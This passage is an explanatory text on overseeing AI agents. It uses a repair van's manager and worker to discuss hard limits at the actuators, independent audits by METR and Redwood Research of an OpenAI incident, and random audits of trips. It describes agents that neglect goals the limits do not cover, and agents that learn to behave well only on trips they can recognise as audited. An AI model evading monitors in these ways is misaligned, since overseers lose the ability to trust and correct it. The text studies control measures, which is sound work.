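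Hard limits at the actuators deal directly with the slow route. A limiter that holds the van to 20 km/h near the school works regardless of what the label has come to mean or how many plans the manager has tried. This requires a reliable position signal and a safe response if the signal fails. A filter that plans ahead also takes computing time. It made each training step about five times slower in the drone simulation, though the increase was only about 13% in a more detailed simulator. A worker trained with the limiter may come to rely on it, as the drone did. The van's fairness rule doesn't correspond to any actuator, so a manager could neglect the south without violating any of these limits.

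Independent audits can catch failures that a company has reason to overlook, but they require time and access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such incidents could take weeks or months. Access can also compromise independence. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared confidential information and had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

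An auditor of the repair company could compare the van's tracker data with the approved labels on 50 random trips labelled slow. If the worker speeds on one such trip in ten, the auditor has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one case. If it speeds on one in a hundred, the chance falls to 39%. Neither the manager nor the worker must be able to recognise the audited trips, because an agent that can could learn to drive slowly only on those.
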